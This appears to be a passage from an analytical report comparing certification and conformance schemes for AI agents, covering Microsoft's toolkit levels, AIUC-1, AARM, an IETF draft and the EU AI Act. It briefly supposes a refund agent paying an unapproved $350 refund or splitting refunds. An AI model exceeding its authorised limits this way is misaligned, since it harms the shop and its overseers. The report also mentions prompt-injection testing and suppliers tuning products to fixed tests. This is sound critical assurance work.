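The table lists no tests for the audit log, which even Baseline requires, for the TypeScript and .NET libraries. On this evidence alone, neither library qualifies for any level. Microsoft may have run more tests than it listed, but it asks other organisations to link to evidence for every claim and should do the same for its own libraries.

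### Registration by pull request

An outside organisation registers through a pull request, which asks the project's maintainers to accept an edit to a public file. The request should give the product's name, its level, a contact and a link to the test results. An organisation with a proprietary product can show the results to the maintainers alone, under a confidentiality agreement. The product needs at least one deployment, which can be an evaluation.

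Microsoft's register, *Adopters*, records much less. It has columns for the organisation, industry, use case, start date and contact, but none for the level or the test results, and its instructions for new entries don't mention either. NIST's POSIX register at least listed the tested machine and the laboratory.

Microsoft listed four outside products as conformant in June 2026: Dayos and Provedit at Standard, and Nobulex and chamber at Baseline. The register listed only Dayos as in production use, and the other three as under evaluation or in pilot. According to their descriptions, Provedit signs policy decisions that the toolkit has already made, and Nobulex produces receipts for audit trails. Neither description mentions intercepting a tool call, which B-1 requires. These products may rely on Microsoft's engine to intercept calls. If so, the level applies to the product and the engine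 together, and a buyer who installed only Nobulex would not get a Baseline product.

The scheme has little protection against tuning to the test. The tests are public and fixed, adopters run them on their own products, and nobody tries new variants. The scheme doesn't require retesting when the product changes, and claims have no expiry date. If Microsoft publishes version 2.0 of a specification, a claim based on version 1.0 stays valid for the text it covered. Microsoft sensibly asks adopters to record the version, but an old claim could still stand after the engine it described is no longer in use.

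The scheme also has no way to record partial results, and a self-assessment by Microsoft shows how a summary can omit them. Microsoft reports that the toolkit meets 25 of 25 requirements in the Agentic Trust Framework, a set of controls from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. Microsoft's *ATF Conformance Assessment* (2026) counts partially met requirements as met, including 5 of the 15 in the first three groups. The assessment begins by stating that it is not a certification or an outside audit, but a reader who sees only "25/25" won't learn that.

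Microsoft wrote the specifications, the tests and the reference product, and its project keeps the register. In April 2026 it said it intended to move the toolkit to a foundation, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft releases open-source toolkit to govern autonomous AI agents*. A foundation could appoint someone other than Microsoft to review claims. Without that review, a conformance level is the adopter's declaration, not a certification.

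### What AIUC-1 covers

AIUC-1 comes closer to testing the behaviour promise, because its tests involve the whole agent. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup, launched it in 2025. Its requirements cover data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. Aguardic, a vendor that advises on compliance with the standard, counts 49 requirements. All seven on data and privacy are mandatory, while some of the nine on security are optional. AIUC updates the standard every quarter, according to the audit firm Sensiba, so a certificate should state which edition it covers.

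Aguardic points out that technical controls can enforce some requirements, while others call only for documents and procedures. *What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026) gives examples of both. Under security and reliability, assessors look at attacks that plant instructions in the text an agent reads, invented facts and unauthorised tool calls. Documents are the natural evidence for accountability, which involves approval processes, plans for AI failures and checks on suppliers.

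Safety and society are less clear. Sigman includes outside testing among the safety measures. But Zeltser, a security executive, warns in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that a supplier can satisfy some judgement-based requirements in these two areas with documents alone, and advises buyers to look at the specific tests behind those requirements. A written procedure for reviewing harmful replies is useful, but it doesn't show how often the agent produces such replies.

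Tests for unauthorised tool calls seem the most relevant to the refund policy, but they might not cover it. An agent that pays a $350 refund without approval uses a permitted tool and breaks only the limit on the amount. The shop should ask AIUC whether it tested the shop's refund policy or a general list of forbidden tools.

Certification usually takes four to eight weeks. The supplier chooses which agent to submit. AIUC looks for gaps in the controls and documents, then helps the supplier close them and runs attack tests on the agent in production. An accredited auditor reviews the evidence and decides whether the agent conforms. Testing in production should make it harder for a supplier to submit a version made just for the test, as NextGen allegedly did with its health software.

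### Scope and test counts

AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", as Zeltser notes, so the supplier decides what counts as one and which tools and data the examination includes. The scope statement therefore matters as much here as it did for Windows NT. KPMG (2026) announced that it was the first of the Big Four accounting firms to achieve AIUC-1 certification. The certificate covers one product, aIQ Capture, so it gives clients no assurance about KPMG's other agents.

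Suppliers often advertise the number of tests. KPMG's product went through more than 900, and Fieldguide (2026), which sells AI software to auditors, describes certification as involving thousands of adversarial scenarios based on real incidents. These are substantial efforts, but a total gives little information about any one risk. Suppose an agent passed 900 independent tests, 90 of which concerned unauthorised payments. By the 3/*n* rule, the upper bound on its violation rate would be about 0.3 per cent for all the tests together but 3.3 per cent for payments. A buyer therefore needs the number of tests and failures for each type of risk.

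AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter between annual audits. This is a strength, because agents change often and none of the older programmes required such frequent retests. But a supplier that updates its agent every week will still release about 13 versions between retests. Zeltser also warns that the certificate reflects only the annual audit, so a buyer should ask for the latest quarterly results as well.

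### A certifier that sells insurance

AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for AI agents. It also accredits the auditors, which an outside accreditation body does for many other standards. The supplier chooses its auditor from the accredited firms, which include Schellman, where Sigman works, and the British standards body BSI. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* states that BSI audits operational controls (governance, policies and processes). BSI's name on a report therefore doesn't mean that BSI tested how the agent responds to attacks.

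Zeltser compares the arrangement with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and ratings became inflated. Zeltser also cites Zack Korman, another critic, who finds conflicts of interest at every step. AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because they would bear the losses if a certified agent failed.

The founders' argument has some force, but how much depends on what the insurance pays out. Suppose a supplier brings AIUC $60,000 a year in fees and premiums, and ignoring a fault adds a 2 per cent chance of a claim for the full amount of cover. With cover of $1 million, ignoring the fault costs AIUC an average of $20,000 a year, so AIUC gains by ignoring it if that keeps the customer. With cover of $5 million, the average cost is $100,000, and AIUC would do better to insist on a repair. Insurance also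 gives AIUC no incentive to find faults that harm people without leading to a claim, or faults in agents that it certifies but doesn't insure.

AIUC's help with closing gaps creates a separate problem, because if AIUC helps write a safeguard and then designs the tests for it, the tests may repeat any mistake in the safeguard. Microsoft's POSIX laboratory was in a similar position with the conformance document it helped draft. The outside auditor reduces this risk only if it examines the tests as well as the results.

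AIUC could deal with much of this through disclosure. An AIUC-1 report could state whether AIUC insures the agent, for how much, and what help it gave before the tests. Desai, whose firm Schellman was the first accredited auditor, wants disclosure from assessors under the White House accord. AIUC has also arranged with the Cloud Security Alliance to include its certificates in the alliance's public STAR Registry, which could help buyers find old certificates if AIUC closes.

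### The accountants' version

In October 2026 AIUC announced a joint certification with the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants. The partners describe it as the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). Going by the title of theprofessions.cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026), the certification combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2. SOC 2 is an accountant's report on a company's general controls, such as security controls, and doesn't cover risks specific to agents.

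A supplier that advertises the certification in December 2026 is describing a pilot. The full launch is expected in early 2027, according to Journal of Accountancy, the AICPA's magazine.

The AICPA's involvement could improve the auditing, since accountants already work under professional rules on independence, but it doesn't by itself separate AIUC's testing from its insurance business. SOC 2 also hasn't stopped suppliers from choosing lenient auditors. Zeltser writes that audit firms compete for repeat business, and that promises of a "fast and easy" audit have threatened the credibility of SOC reports. The word "independent" will be more convincing if the launch version states who may run the attack tests.

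### AARM

AARM's *Conformance Requirements* comes from a working group and applies to systems that check agents' actions before they run. AARM Core has six mandatory requirements, and AARM Extended adds three recommended ones. The five decisions AARM permits are the same as those in Microsoft's B-3, which may explain why B-3 doesn't match Microsoft's own draft.

AARM requires more than Microsoft does in two useful ways. It covers every action an agent initiates, not only tool calls. It also requires the system to track earlier actions, so a conforming product would have the information it needs to catch split refunds.

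AARM also requires the system to consider whether each action fits the agent's stated intent. This is hard to test because AARM's list gives no measure of a good fit. A certifier would have to turn the requirement into assertions before any system could pass or fail.

An applicant must compile evidence for each requirement, run the system in production with real agent workloads and contact the working group's community before applying. A conformance report follows within 14 days. This process is stronger than Microsoft's because someone other than the maker reviews the evidence, although the applicant still produces it. Buyers should ask who the reviewers were and whether they sell competing or related products. The published requirements set no expiry date.

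### A draft method for checking records

Not every document on the website of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) is an internet standard. *Agent Accountability* (Mih, 2026) proposes a way to test software that checks agents' records. It is an individual submission that the IETF has not adopted, and it expires on 1 February 2027. A supplier that claims to follow "the IETF standard" on agent accountability because of this draft is misleading its customers.

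The draft deals with records that may each be genuine but don't fit together. For example, the shop might have a valid approval for $250 and a valid payment record for $350. Each would pass a check by itself, and only comparing them would show that nobody had approved the payment. Mih proposes a list of the records each case must contain and exact rules for comparing them. The checking software must refuse to judge some of the test cases because their records are defective.

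Mih reports a trial in which two independently written constructions agreed on fewer than half of the shared test cases. Part of the disagreement came from a condition that neither side had stated, much like the checksum dispute at the 1979 bake-off. The method would help an auditor reconstruct what an agent did with a customer's money. It doesn't test how the agent behaves, and a customer can't get a certificate under it.

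### What the EU AI Act recognises

Microsoft publishes a table that links its levels to laws and standards, including three articles of the EU AI Act. It calls the table indicative and leaves the decision on compliance to the buyer's lawyers, but a column headed "What AGT conformance satisfies" could lead a buyer to think that a level provides legal cover.

Under Article 40 of the Act, authorities presume that a high-risk AI system that conforms to a harmonised standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers (a *presumption of conformity*). This applies only if a European standards body wrote the standard at the European Commission's request and the Commission has published its reference in the EU's Official Journal. Microsoft wrote the toolkit's specifications itself, so passing the toolkit's suite creates no presumption. AIUC-1 and AARM create none either. A supplier can still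 use the results as evidence, but has to explain how they show that its system meets each legal requirement.

For the three articles, the results would cover only part of what the law requires:

| Article | Microsoft's level and reason | What the article also involves |
|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Baseline: the policy engine covers high-risk actions | A continuing process to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life |
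| 12, logging | Baseline: the chained audit log | Logs that record the events relevant to risks and monitoring |
| 14, human oversight | Standard: STEP_UP and DEFER send actions to a person | People who understand the system's limits and can override or stop it |

The entry for Article 14 also depends on two decisions that the draft policy engine specification doesn't contain. Microsoft's label for Article 12 is "tamper-evident logging", but the article requires automatic logs and doesn't use that term, so the toolkit may offer more protection than the law requires.

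A buyer should also take the dates when the Act's obligations take effect from its current text rather than from a supplier's brochure. When Microsoft launched the toolkit in April 2026, it said the obligations for high-risk systems would take effect in August 2026, although the Commission had proposed in November 2025 to postpone them. The shop's refund agent would probably not count as high-risk, in which case none of the three articles would apply to it, but they would matter to a company whose agent screens job applicants.

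### Comparing the schemes

For a shop choosing a refund agent today, the most useful of these documents would be a recent AIUC-1 report that names the shop's agent and includes the results for payments. Results from Microsoft's suite would add helpful evidence about one component. Neither would show that the agent can't pay an unapproved $350 refund through a browser.

| Question | Microsoft's levels | AIUC-1 | AARM | Mih's draft |
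|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does it examine? | Mainly the policy engine, log and agent identities | One agent and its supplier's procedures | A system that controls agents' actions | Software that checks records |
| Against which text? | Microsoft's specifications, some still drafts | AIUC's standard, updated quarterly | Six mandatory and three recommended requirements | An individual draft |
| Who tests? | The adopter | AIUC, with a separate audit by a firm it accredits | The applicant, with a review of the evidence | Whoever writes the software |
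| What is the coverage? | Nine test files, none named for the wire protocol | Depends on the agent, tools and data that the supplier submits | Evidence for each requirement | Valid, invalid and must-refuse cases |
| Where do failures appear? | Nowhere in the register | Buyers should ask for the audit report and retest results | Buyers should ask for the conformance report | In the checking software's output |
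| What discourages gaming? | Very little, since the tests are fixed and public | Tests in production and quarterly retests | Required use in production | Shared test cases with fixed answers |
| When does the claim lapse? | No expiry date | Annual audit | No expiry date | Users must recheck after changes to the records or rules |

### Questions for a buyer

A buyer can send these questions to any supplier that presents a certificate:

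- Which agent, model version, tools and logins did the examination cover, and what else can our agent use to act?
- Can we see every requirement, with its test or the reason why it has none?
- Did the tests run on your product or on a component that another company made?
- Who ran the tests, who paid for them, and what else do the testers sell to you?
- How many tests did the product fail, including in earlier attempts, and on which requirements?
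- Which requirements did you meet with documents alone?
- Did the testers use any requests that your developers had not seen?
- When was the last retest, and what have you changed since then?
- May we try an unapproved $350 refund on a test account, through every route the agent has?
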